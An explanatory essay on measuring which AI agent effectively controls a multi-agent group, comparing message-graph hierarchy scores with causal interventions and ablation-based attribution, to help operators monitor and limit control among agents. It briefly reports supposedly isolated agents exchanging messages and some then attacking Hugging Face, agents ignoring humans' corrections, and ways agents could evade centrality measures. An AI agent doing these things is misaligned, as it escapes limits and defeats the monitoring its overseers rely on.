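# Measuring effective control among AI agents by causal influence instead of message topology

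## Messages, influence and control among AI agents

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that chooses and takes its own steps towards a goal a person has set. Organisations now run such agents in groups. One agent may plan a program while another writes it and a third tests it, or a buyer's agent may negotiate with a supplier's. Agents that coordinate with one another or adapt to one another's behaviour form a multi-agent system. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, warns that examining the agents one at a time cannot reveal the failures of such a system, because each agent's decisions depend on what the others decide.

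Many of these groups have a leader. Often a designer appoints one, called an orchestrator, to hand out subtasks and assemble the answer. But agents also produce leaders on their own. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with four identical agents, each of which held some of the facts needed for a decision. Each agent had the right to read one message and could give that right to another agent. Most gave it away, and when the agents had a round of planning beforehand, the group came close to forming a hub like one a designer would have drawn. When the experimenters capped the reading so that no agent could see every fact, the agents built chains of relays, mostly trees with two levels. A group's design documents therefore may not show who leads it, and an outside observer has to work that out from what the agents do, usually starting with their messages.

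### The message graph

The message record is the log of messages between agents that an observer can see. It may be incomplete or misleading. The observer can use it to draw the message graph, in which each agent is a node and an edge runs from the sender of a message to its receiver. *MOC* (2026), which models communication among language-model agents, treats each edge in such a graph as a flow of information. It stores the graph as a square table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if an edge runs from agent *i* to agent *j*.

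*Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) defines an edge more literally, as the output of agent *i* going into the prompt of agent *j*. The software runs the agents in the order the graph specifies, and each agent's prompt contains its role, the user's question and the messages that arrive along its edges. This graph is accurate because the system runs on it. A graph assembled afterwards from a log is not guaranteed to be accurate, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from treating it as if it specified how the system runs.

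Even an accurate message graph can fail to show which agent leads. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four common designs. The independent design has no edges, and in the decentralised design every agent writes to every other. The centralised design has edges in both directions between an orchestrator and each worker, and the hybrid design adds edges between all the workers. With five agents, these designs have 0, 20, 8 and 20 edges respectively. The decentralised and hybrid graphs are identical, even though one agent in the hybrid design assigns the work.

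### Why anyone wants a measure

Enforcing a limit on how far one agent may direct others requires a way to measure how far it does. People are already writing such limits. *AESP* (2026), an economic protocol for AI agents, arranges agents in a tree with a human at the root and sets a configurable maximum depth of five. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists delegation depth among six ceilings that the infrastructure tracks and no agent can renegotiate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "span of control" from management theory, where it means the limit on the hierarchical authority a single manager can exercise, and asks how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee.

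Enforcing limits on depth and span requires knowing what the hierarchy is. *AESP* and *Bounded Agents* define it as the chain of registered delegations, which is sensible if the concern is permissions or spending. But suppose a person authorises five agents directly. The depth is one, and it stays one even if four of the agents do whatever the fifth does, so the group can stay within the limit while one agent controls it. This has been a practical concern since July 2026, when, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

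### One group, three records

All the measures that follow can be illustrated with a small example of five agents, A to E. In each round, A picks option 0 or option 1 by tossing a fair coin. In the next round, B, C, D and E each independently take A's option with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1. The options could be anything with consequences, such as which of two suppliers to order from.

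On average, 3.6 of the other four agents pick 1 in the round after A picks 1, compared with only 0.4 after A picks 0. All four follow A in about 66 per cent of rounds (0.9 to the fourth power). A is in charge by any ordinary standard, since the others usually copy it and nothing they do affects its coin toss.

Here are three message records, all for exactly this behaviour.

| Record | Messages in the record | Edges out of A | Edges into A | Edges out of B |
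|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes to B, C, D and E | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | As in record 1, and each of the four replies to A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | B writes to A, C, D and E; no message from A appears | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Record 1 fits the behaviour. Record 2 comes from the same group, but the agents that receive messages from A now reply. Its graph matches the centralised design of Lu and colleagues, with A as the orchestrator, so an ordinary system could produce it without anyone intending to mislead. Because every edge from A is now matched by an edge back to A, the graph still shows that A is central, but the direction of the edges no longer shows that A ranks above the other agents.

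Record 3 is worse because an observer who had only this record would name B as the leader, although nobody's choice depends on what B writes. A's choices still reach the other agents by some route that the observer does not log. The graph has the same shape as in record 1, with B in A's place, so this observer would have no more reason for doubt than one who had record 1 and named A.

A record can mislead because it contains messages that changed nobody's actions, or because it lacks messages that did. It can also mislead when influence takes an indirect route. The influence may pass through a relay, an agent that hands on another's decisions without making its own, so that the graph has no edge between the agent that decides and the agent that acts. Or it may not travel by message at all. Gradient Institute recounts an experiment with several agents that shared a file system. One agent imagined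 a contact list and asked another to use it, and the other created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had once existed and turned all their efforts to recovering it, although humans kept telling them that there had never been a list. An observer who looked only at messages would miss the file, which was much of the reason the agents searched for the list.

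### Four things that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls an agent "the leader" might mean that it sends the most messages, that the group would fail without it, that it changes what the others do, or that it controls them. An agent can fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Messages sent are the easiest to count, but record 3 shows that they can be weak evidence of influence. The attention an agent receives is slightly better evidence, but it doesn't prove influence either. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents formed their own networks, and communication gathered around larger or stronger models and around agents with particular prompts. A stronger pull towards prominent agents improved the group's accuracy when those agents were also the more capable ones. The benefit depended on this match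 between prominence and competence, which message counts cannot establish.

An agent's importance to task success is how much the group's score changes when someone removes or alters the agent. An agent can be important in this sense without affecting any other agent. Lu and colleagues also compute importance scores for their independent design, in which the agents exchange nothing and the system returns the first attempt that succeeds. A good solver raises the group's score in that design. An agent can also influence others without being important to the task. If the right option each round in the five-agent group depends on a separate coin that no agent can see, B, C, D and E are right half the time whether or not A is in the group. A then has no importance to the task, though it still influences the others' choices exactly as much as before.

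Influence is the change in one agent's actions that a change in another agent's messages or decisions causes. The idea is an old one in political science. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" all drivers to keep to the right. They do, and nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman who sends the traffic left at a crossing where it normally goes straight ahead does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have done something else. Dahl turns this into a number. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the respondent acts in a certain way if the other party makes its move, and $p_2$ the probability if it does not. The amount of power is

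$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 0.01 chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so $M$ is the difference, 0.98. For A and B in the example, B picks option 1 with probability 0.9 after A has picked 1 and with probability 0.1 after A has picked 0, so $M$ from A to B is 0.8. $M$ from B to A is zero. $M$ can also be negative. Dahl gives the example of a son who would otherwise stay at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. The father has a strong effect on his son, but not the one he wanted.

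Influence amounts to effective control only when it is strong, one-sided and over the consequential actions of other agents, regardless of the message graph. If A and B copied each other equally faithfully, each would influence the other but neither would control the other. If A determined only the typeface of B's reports, its influence over the typeface might be perfect, but its control over B would be trivial. No particular value of $M$ marks the point where influence becomes control, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how strong the influence must be.

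The phrase "effective control" comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model a superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability $E$, and a subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability $e$. If the superior knows the options, she picks the one she prefers. If she does not, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might do worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$. With a busy superior ($E = 0.2$) and a diligent subordinate ($e = 0.8$), his choice prevails in 64 per cent of cases and she decides in 20 per cent, though she has the right to overrule him in all of them. In the remaining 16 per cent neither is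 informed and nothing happens. A wide span of control makes it harder for her to stay informed about each subordinate, which is one reason span matters. A register of delegations records formal authority, so every entry could be correct even when someone else holds the real authority.

Go-betweens also often have influence without control. Dahl describes a corporation in which the president announces new policies and the top officials immediately comply. An investigation then shows that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. The president's announcements do change what the officials do, so a test that varied only the announcements would show strong influence, even though the decisions come from the head of sales.

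### What a measurement has to fix

Dahl thought that simply saying A has power over B was not very informative or even accurate, and that anyone making this claim should specify the base of the power, the means of using it, its amount and its scope. Applying the same standard to groups of agents means specifying whose actions are in question, over what time span, and compared with what alternative.

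The question of whose actions an agent influences includes which actions it influences. A may settle which supplier B orders from and have no effect on how B words the order. The number of agents that respond also matters, and it can't simply be combined with the strength of the effect into a single measure. Dahl could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with a probability near one, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer to the question of who had more power would be arbitrary. The same difficulty arises in comparing an agent that has complete influence over one other with an agent that has an influence of 0.8 over four.

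Timing matters because an effect follows its cause and may not last. In the example, A's choice has an effect of 0.8 on B's choice one round later. After two rounds the effect is zero, because A has tossed its coin again and B follows the new result. An observer who compared the two agents' choices within the same round, or two rounds apart, would conclude that A had no influence.

An agent's measured influence depends on the alternative used for comparison, which is easy to overlook and can change even the sign of the result. Suppose A picks option 1, and B then picks 1 with probability 0.9. If A had picked 0, the probability would have been 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the comparison is instead with a group without A, the difference depends on what B does when left alone. It is 0.4 if B tosses a coin, 0.9 if B falls back on option 0, and −0.1 if B falls back on option 1. In the last case,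 A seems to have made B slightly less likely to pick 1, even though B responds to A the same way throughout. An influence score can't be interpreted without the reference state, which is Lu and colleagues' term for whatever stands in for the agent. They treat the choice of reference state as part of the question.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, each decide independently every morning whether to take an umbrella to work. On half of all mornings the forecast is for rain, and each takes one with probability 0.9. On the other mornings the probability is 0.1. Ben therefore carries an umbrella on 82 per cent of the mornings when Ana does and on 18 per cent of the mornings when she does not. This difference of 0.64 arises because both respond to the same forecast, but a neighbour who only watches them might think that Ben copies Ana.

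An intervention is a change that the experimenter makes to the system, rather than one he only observes. If the neighbour tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to hand Ana an umbrella or hide hers, Ben will carry his on half the mornings when she has one and half the mornings when she doesn't. The difference is zero because both of them had been following the forecast.

A counterfactual question is about one past occasion. Last Tuesday, Ana and Ben both carried umbrellas. If Ana had left hers at home and everything else had been the same, would Ben have left his at home too? He would not, because he had read the same forecast as Ana.

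The five agents are in the same situation as the flatmates, with A in place of the forecast and any two of the others in place of Ana and Ben. B and C pick the same option in 82 per cent of rounds although neither affects the other. This makes record 3 more misleading than it looked. The observer sees B write to C, and sees their choices agree far more often than expected by chance. Both observations support the conclusion that B influences C, but it is false. Dahl's requirement of a time lag helps here, because B and C act in the same round. If C followed A one round later than B did, the timing would also fit the false conclusion.

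It also shows a gap in Dahl's formula. He deliberately avoided the question of causation and wrote $p_1$ and $p_2$ as ordinary conditional probabilities, which can be estimated from observation alone. Computed that way, $M$ would be 0.64 for B's influence on C's slower version. To measure influence, $p_1$ and $p_2$ have to be the probabilities that result when someone sets the other agent's choice. Pang and Wang (2025) make the same distinction for flocks of birds in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*. They take "X influences Y" to mean that changing X will change Y, and they object to using the word "influence" for the statistical quantities that researchers compute from recorded flight paths.

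Computer scientists write an intervention as *do*(·), with the new setting inside the brackets. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies interventions to single agents. It treats a run as a chain of states, decisions and tool results, changes one link, and has the agent redo every later decision, so that effects are measured from interventions "rather than off the surface trace". A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one rerun is weak evidence, and the method repeats the run many times to get a distribution of outcomes. *MACIE* (2025) applies counterfactuals to groups, estimating what the outcome would have been if one agent had acted differently. It replaces that agent's actions and predicts how all the agents would respond using a learned causal model, whose accuracy limits the accuracy of the estimate.

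Interventions cannot answer every counterfactual question, even in a system as small as the example. Suppose A and B both picked 1 in some round, and we want to know whether B would have picked 0 if A had. In one version of the system, B copies A except when a private random draw, with probability 0.1, makes it do the opposite. B followed A in this round, so it would certainly have picked 0. In another version, B draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks 1 if the number is below 0.9 when A has picked 1, or below 0.1 when A has picked 0. B's number in this round must have been below 0.9. There is a 1/9 chance that it was also below 0.1, in which case B would have picked 1 whatever A did, so the probability that B would have picked 0 is 8/9. Both versions of B give the same 0.9 and 0.1 in every experiment that sets A's choice and lets B draw afresh. To tell them apart, the experimenter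 has to rerun the round with B's original random draw.

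## Hierarchy scores computed from the message graph

A hierarchy score is a number, computed from the message graph, that measures how far the graph is ordered from top to bottom. These scores come from network science, where researchers apply them to food webs, gene regulation and supply chains.

Hierarchy scores computed from the message graph assume that an edge represents influence. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek, 2012) aims to arrange nodes in levels, with each node above the ones it influences, and it counts a node as influenced if a directed edge leads to it. This is reasonable for a map of gene regulation, where edges stand for effects that biologists have found, but an edge in a message graph shows only that one agent wrote to another.

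### Reach, cycles and levels

Mones and colleagues begin with how much of the graph each node can reach. The local reaching centrality of node *i*, written $C_R(i)$, is the share of the other nodes that can be reached from *i* by following edges in their direction. If $C_R^{max}$ is the largest of these values and $N$ the number of nodes, the global reaching centrality is

$$GRC = \frac{\sum_i \left[C_R^{max} - C_R(i)\right]}{N-1}.$$

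The score equals 1 when one node reaches all the others and the others reach none, and 0 when every node reaches equally many. A chain of command in which A writes to B, B to C, C to D and D to E scores only 0.625, because B, C and D also reach some nodes. The score therefore measures how concentrated reach is at the top, which differs a little from how orderly the graph is. Mones and colleagues generated 1,000 graphs of each of several types, each with 2,000 nodes. Random graphs averaged 0.058 and branching trees 0.997. Scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links, averaged 0.127.

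Flow hierarchy starts from cycles, which are paths that follow the edges and return to where they began. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, calls them "natural enemies of hierarchies", since nobody in a circle of bosses is at the top. The score comes from Luo and Magee (2010), in *Detecting Evolving Patterns of Self-Organizing Networks by Flow Hierarchy Measurement*, and is simply

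$$\text{flow hierarchy} = \frac{\text{number of edges in no cycle}}{\text{number of edges}}.$$

The textbook's example graph has 20 edges, 12 of which are in no cycle, so its flow hierarchy is 0.6. The textbook calls this measure "too lenient" because any graph without cycles gets a perfect 1. For example, if B, C, D and E all write to A, and A writes to nobody, A has four bosses, yet flow hierarchy is 1. Global reaching centrality is 0.0625 for the same graph, because no agent reaches more than one other.

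Flow hierarchy can also score a graph too low. Suppose five agents are strictly ranked and each writes to everyone below it. The graph has ten edges and no cycles, so the score is 1. If a logging error swaps the sender and receiver on the edge from the highest agent to the lowest, every edge lies on some cycle and the score drops to 0. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) presents flow hierarchy alongside a measure that is less sensitive to such an error, the smallest share of edges that must be removed to eliminate all cycles. In this example, that share is one edge in ten.

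Trophic incoherence borrows an idea from ecology, where a species' trophic level is its height in the food web. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, give every node *n* a height $h_n$ and choose the heights so that each edge climbs as nearly as possible by one level. Let $w_{mn}$ be the weight of the edge from *m* to *n*, which is 1 if all edges count equally, and let $W$ be the total weight of all the edges. The incoherence is the error that remains with the best choice of heights:

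$$F_0 = \min_h \; \frac{1}{W} \sum_{m \to n} w_{mn}\,\bigl[1 - (h_n - h_m)\bigr]^2.$$

$F_0$ is 0 if every edge climbs exactly one level and 1 if the best heights are the same at both ends of every edge. A strong hierarchy therefore has a low $F_0$ but a high value on the other two scores. The average climb per edge is $1 - F_0$. MacKay and colleagues report an $F_0$ of 0.08 for the food web of the Ythan estuary and 0.51 for a worldwide network of book translations. For trade between industries, they report 0.46 in Saudi Arabia and 0.63 in the United States.

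Finding the best heights takes one linear equation for each node:

$$(w_n^{in} + w_n^{out})\,h_n - \sum_m (w_{mn} + w_{nm})\,h_m = w_n^{in} - w_n^{out},$$

where $w_n^{in}$ and $w_n^{out}$ are the total weights of the edges into and out of *n*. The right-hand side is what node *n* receives minus what it sends. If every node sends exactly as much as it receives, all the right-hand sides are zero, equal heights solve the equations, and $F_0$ is 1.

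Heights rise from sender to receiver, so a leader in a message graph has the lowest height, the opposite of an organisation chart. Reversing every edge reverses the heights but leaves $F_0$ unchanged. An $F_0$ of 0 can therefore mean either that one agent instructs four or that four instruct one, and the observer has to look at the heights to tell which.

### The scores on the three records

All three message records come from the same behaviour, in which A tosses a coin and the others usually copy it.

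| Record | Global reaching centrality | Flow hierarchy | Trophic incoherence $F_0$ | Agent at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A writes to the others | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2: the others also reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 3: B writes to the others; A's messages are missing | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |

Record 1 is maximally hierarchical by each of these scores, because A reaches every other agent, the others reach none, there are no cycles, and each edge goes up one level.

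In record 2, the four agents' replies move all three scores from the strongest possible hierarchy to none. Each agent that replies can now reach A and, through A, the other agents, so all five agents have the same reach. Each message and its reply form a cycle of two edges, so all eight edges are in cycles. Every agent sends as many messages as it receives, so the heights are equal. If only B replies, the scores are intermediate, with global reaching centrality at 0.75, flow hierarchy at 0.6 and $F_0$ at 0.4.

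The less strict measure of cycles also fails to place A at the top of the hierarchy. An observer would have to remove four of the eight edges to eliminate the cycles in record 2. Removing the replies would leave A at the top, while removing A's own messages would leave it at the bottom, and the graph gives no reason to prefer either.

The centralised, decentralised and hybrid designs that Lu and colleagues compare also each score 0, 0 and 1, because every edge in them is matched by one in the opposite direction. An observer could not use these scores to tell a group with an orchestrator from one without. The independent design has no edges, so computing its flow hierarchy or $F_0$ would require dividing by zero. NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing graphs, reports an error when used to compute the flow hierarchy of such a graph.

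Record 3 gets the same perfect scores as record 1, but with the wrong agent on top. MacKay and colleagues designed their trophic levels to be robust when a researcher computes them for only part of a network. But cutting a network off at some distance from the nodes of interest is different from losing the messages of the one agent that matters.

### How common replies are

Record 2 would matter little if agents rarely answered one another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 language-model agents choose whom to talk to. Each agent had a fixed persona, wrote its own memories and had no goal. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. The experimenters ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

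Reciprocity in direct messages averaged 0.82 across the ten worlds, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If reciprocity has its usual meaning, the share of edges matched by an edge in the opposite direction, then at least 82 per cent of the edges in a typical world lay in cycles. Flow hierarchy in such a world was therefore at most 0.18, regardless of how the agents influenced one another.

The score also depends on the period the log covers. Almost all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours the connected core of the network had shrunk to a few pairs. A graph of the whole run would include every pair that ever exchanged a message, while a graph of the last hour would include hardly any. In the random graphs that Mones and colleagues tested, global reaching centrality fell as the average number of links rose, and it vanished in dense graphs. Logging for longer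 could therefore lower the score without any change in who led.

Some evidence also supports graph scores. Of the 37 quantities that Alisch and colleagues tracked, including properties of the network, 32 were stable across the ten worlds. Some of the same pairs of agents formed lasting ties in several worlds, more often than chance or individual sociability would explain, although this result held only in the main configuration. The shape of a message network can therefore be a real property of a population of agents that can be measured repeatedly. But it depends on the model, so a score that is unusual for one model may be ordinary for another. Groups running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more lasting partners than the groups in the main experiment, which ran on a Qwen model.

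### Weighting edges by volume

An obvious reply to record 2 is that not all messages are equal. If A sends long instructions and the others send back "done", the observer should give A's edges more weight. Suppose A sends nine units of text to each agent for every unit that comes back. By symmetry B, C, D and E all have the same height. Let $z$ be the difference between their height and A's. The error is then

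$$F(z) = \frac{9(z-1)^2 + (-z-1)^2}{10},$$

which is smallest at $z = 0.8$, where it equals 0.36. This lies between the Ythan food web and the Saudi economy, so a fair amount of the hierarchy survives, and the heights correctly put A at one end by itself.

Adding weights doesn't change flow hierarchy, because every edge is still in a cycle, but it improves global reaching centrality somewhat. In the weighted version that Mones and colleagues propose, each reachable node counts as the average weight of the edges on the shortest path to it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A scores 0.9 and each of the others scores 0.4, which gives a global value of 0.5. Doubling all the weights would double the global value, so two groups are comparable only if their weights are on the same scale.

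But volume is a poor guide to who directs whom. If A sends a share $s$ of the text on each link, the incoherence is $F_0 = 4s(1-s)$. This is 0.36 at both $s = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, but A is at opposite ends of the hierarchy in the two cases. The second case is ordinary, since a manager may send one line and get a long report back. In the example, A needs to send only a single digit, while an agent that explains why it chose its supplier will write far more. The weighted score would then indicate a moderately strong hierarchy with A at the bottom.

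The agents also choose the message volume, as well as whether to reply. In the experiments of *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, the receiving agent decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to allow on each link. More generally, members of a network can lower their measured centrality by choosing their links, as Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*.

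### What the graph is good for

Graph scores still take much less computation than the behavioural measures, and they do not require rerunning the system. NetworkX computes flow hierarchy by finding sets of nodes that can all reach one another, since an edge is in a cycle exactly when both its ends belong to the same set. This takes time proportional to the number of edges, so an ordinary computer could score the graph of the Hugging Face incident, with its 70,000 messages and files, in moments. Removing each of the 1,200 agents in turn would require at least 1,200 further runs, which would need to take place in a secure copy of the original environment.

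A graph score can also be computed without access to the agents, even from the log of a system that no longer exists. It gives every agent its own reach and height at once. Luo and Magee saw their measure as a way to compare different networks, or one network at different stages of its growth. An operator could likewise use a graph score to notice that a group has begun to gather around one agent, and to decide which agents to test first. The formulas do not depend on what the edges represent, so they can also be applied to a graph of measured influence once such a graph is available.

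Position in the graph can affect what agents come to believe. The best evidence is from *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. Each network began with four unconnected agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step a program proposed links, usually three. For each link, the agent at one end wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate, and the other decided how much communication to accept. The experimenters then fixed the network and ran it for five rounds, in which every agent received information along its incoming edges. They measured the shares of agents that gave false and correct answers in each round, averaged over 50 questions.

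According to the paper, hallucinated claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread. True evidence also spread better from central agents. If this is right, operators who want to limit the spread of errors have good reason to watch the central agents most closely.

This result is less solid than it sounds. The paper shows the spread only as curves and gives no figures for central and peripheral agents. According to the caption, those curves make a different comparison, between networks whose prominent agents were the reliable ones and networks where they were not. The experimenters' program also created part of the prominence, because it was more likely to propose links with a type of agent that already had more traffic. In addition, the agents communicated through the fixed network itself, and its edge weights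 set how much could pass. The experiment therefore supports using a graph that is accurate by construction, but it provides no evidence about a graph that an observer reconstructs from a partial log.

### When agents can see the ranking

Publishing a hierarchy score could change the hierarchy. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) ran groups of 9 to 25 language-model agents on a shared canvas for about an hour per run. Each agent drew on its own grid of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole picture. In the last of four phases, the agents also had to predict how the picture would develop. The system ranked them by their prediction scores and showed the ranking to every agent, and agents could choose to follow the best predictors. Some agents then led and others copied them, until a new pattern appeared elsewhere on the canvas and the leaders changed.

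Auber asks whether the visible scores and ranking produced this hierarchy instead of revealing it. He doubts that they produced all of it, mainly because some agents had already attracted more imitation in an earlier phase, before there was any ranking. But he cannot say whether the ranking amplified the difference, and he proposes running the groups without visible scores to find out. The ranking seems quite likely to have amplified it, since the agents could see the ranking and had an explicit mechanism for following whoever was at the top. An operator can avoid the problem by hiding the scores from the agents.

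The canvas also poses a problem for graph scores because every agent could see every other agent's drawing. A graph of who received information from whom would therefore have edges in both directions between every pair of agents. All three scores would show no hierarchy in either the early phase or the last one, even though the agents were copying some agents more than others.

### When a graph score can be trusted

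A high score is good evidence about who leads only if the observer has a complete record. Record 3 shows what happens when the record is incomplete. A complete record is hard to get because it must cover every route by which one agent can affect another, including shared files such as the imaginary contact list in Gradient Institute's example. An observer can get a nearly complete record in a closed system where all communication passes through one piece of software.

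The observer also needs to verify who sent each message. If the log recorded A's messages to C, D and E under B's name, B would wrongly appear at the top of that part of the graph, which would have a flow hierarchy of 1 and an $F_0$ of 0. This would happen even though the log contained the text of all those messages.

Finally, agents should have to give something up to add or drop a link. Record 2 is complete and every sender in it is genuine, but replying takes the agents almost no effort, so the replies are weak evidence of who directs whom. An edge that represents a payment or a delegated permission is better evidence because an agent gives something up to create it. An edge is also better evidence in a system that builds each agent's prompt from the graph, because an agent there cannot add a link just by writing more and loses information if someone removes one. Such links are less likely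 to be idle, but they do not prove that the receiver acts on what it gets.

Meeting these conditions gives more reason to trust a high score than a low one. The hybrid design of Lu and colleagues has an orchestrator, but it can meet all of the conditions and still score as completely flat.

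## Removing or replacing an agent and running the system again

Experimenters who don't trust the message graph can do an ablation, which means removing an agent, running the system again and seeing what changes. This tests the agents' behaviour directly, so it can work even when the message record is useless, but the result depends on several choices that are easy to get wrong.

### How an ablation works

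The experimenters first choose an outcome, a number they can compute from each run. In the five-agent group, it could be the share of orders that go to the first supplier. They then choose a reference state to stand in for the agent and decide which other agents will be present. Finally, they run the same tasks many times with the agent and many times with the reference state, and compare the average outcomes.

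Leaving the agent's position empty is the most obvious reference state, but it can stop the software from running. If an orchestrator assigns every subtask, the workers have nothing to do without it. Researchers often give such a group a score of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that this can confuse the agent's contribution to the task with the software's need for something in that position.

Replacing the agent with another model keeps the group running, but the result depends on the substitute. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes for agents that ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and the ranking of the agents varied with the substitute. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so using it was much like removing the agent.

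### One removal or every combination

Let $N$ be the full group of $n$ agents, and let $v(S)$ be the average outcome when only the agents in the set $S$ are present. Leave-one-out compares the full group with the group that lacks agent *i*:

$$LOO_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing each agent in turn takes $n+1$ sets of runs for $n$ agents, one for the full group and one for each removal. Each removal leaves all the other agents in place, where they can make up for the missing one.

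The Shapley value also covers smaller groups. Imagine that the agents join an empty group one at a time, and consider every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before agent *i*. The formula requires $v$ for every subset of agents, or 32 subsets for five agents and more than a million for twenty.

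Shapley values take more work to compute than leave-one-out scores, but across all the agents they add up to the group's total result. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that leave-one-out lacks this property, called efficiency. Both methods give identical scores to agents with identical effects and zero to an agent that never changes the outcome. With both, an agent's scores for two outcomes also add up to its score for their sum.

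The Owen and Myerson values are variants of the Shapley value that use extra information about the group. For the Owen value, the experimenters divide the agents into teams and count only the orders in which the members of each team join one after another. For the Myerson value, they supply a graph of who communicates with whom. Agents count as working together only if links within their set connect them, so the value of a disconnected set is the sum of what its connected parts achieve on their own.

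Suppose a task succeeds (outcome 1) if a planner and at least one of two coders are present, and fails (outcome 0) otherwise.

| Method | Planner | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Owen, with the two coders as a team | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen, with the planner and first coder as a team | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Myerson, with no link between the planner and second coder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

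Leave-one-out gives the coders no credit because each can cover for the other. The two Owen rows differ only in how the experimenters grouped the agents into teams. In the Myerson row, the planner and the second coder are linked only through the first coder. They are therefore counted as unable to succeed together without it, although they would, and the second coder loses all its credit.

### What happened in real teams

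Lu and colleagues computed all four values for teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft, and WorkBench has office tasks involving calendars, email and customer records. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five workers with different roles and used the independent, decentralised, centralised or hybrid design. The centralised and hybrid designs also had an orchestrator. The researchers used 100 tasks per benchmark and ran each configuration three times.

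They compared four interventions. Ablation removed the agent. Model replacement gave its role to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Prompt optimisation kept the agent's model but rewrote its instructions. In what they call introspective removal, the team of agents stayed the same, and a language model judge estimated how well the team would have done without the agent. They measured task success on all four benchmarks.

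Their published scores have the opposite sign to the formulas above because they measure the change caused by the intervention. A useful agent has a negative ablation score, and the agent at the top of an ablation ranking is the one the team can most easily do without. An orchestrator's Shapley score of −0.34 means that removing it lowered the success rate by an average of 34 percentage points across the possible groups.

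By this measure, removing an agent reduced success in 73 of 80 cases. In every centralised and hybrid team, removing the orchestrator reduced success the most, by 16 to 34 points. Replacing the orchestrator's model with GPT-OSS-120B generally changed success by between −4 and +3 points, so although these teams needed an orchestrator, either model could do the job about equally well.

Neither result shows how far the workers followed the orchestrator's instructions. The orchestrator also wrote the final answer, so removing it could make the team fail even if the workers had ignored all its instructions. And workers that followed every instruction would do equally well if an equally good orchestrator replaced it.

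Leave-one-out and Shapley mostly ranked the agents in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the intervention. Shapley used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Ablation on PlanCraft cost about $213 for all four designs with leave-one-out and $705 with Shapley. The researchers then intervened on the agents one after another, following each ranking. Average success differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the two rankings, so leave-one-out was nearly as good for choosing which agents to change.

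Part of this agreement comes from agents that a team cannot do without. On LiveCodeBench, only one worker, the coder, can edit the solution, so it will rank as important under any method. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents was 0.113 lower on average. The two methods will probably disagree more when the controller is less obvious than an orchestrator.

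An agent's importance also depended on the intervention. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values from ablation to choose which agent's prompt to improve. When Lu and colleagues tested this approach with one agent per team, they got 44.2 per cent success, compared with 48.0 per cent when they chose the agent by the effect of the new prompt itself. Removing the LiveCodeBench coder severely hurt performance, but giving it a better prompt added only two or three points.

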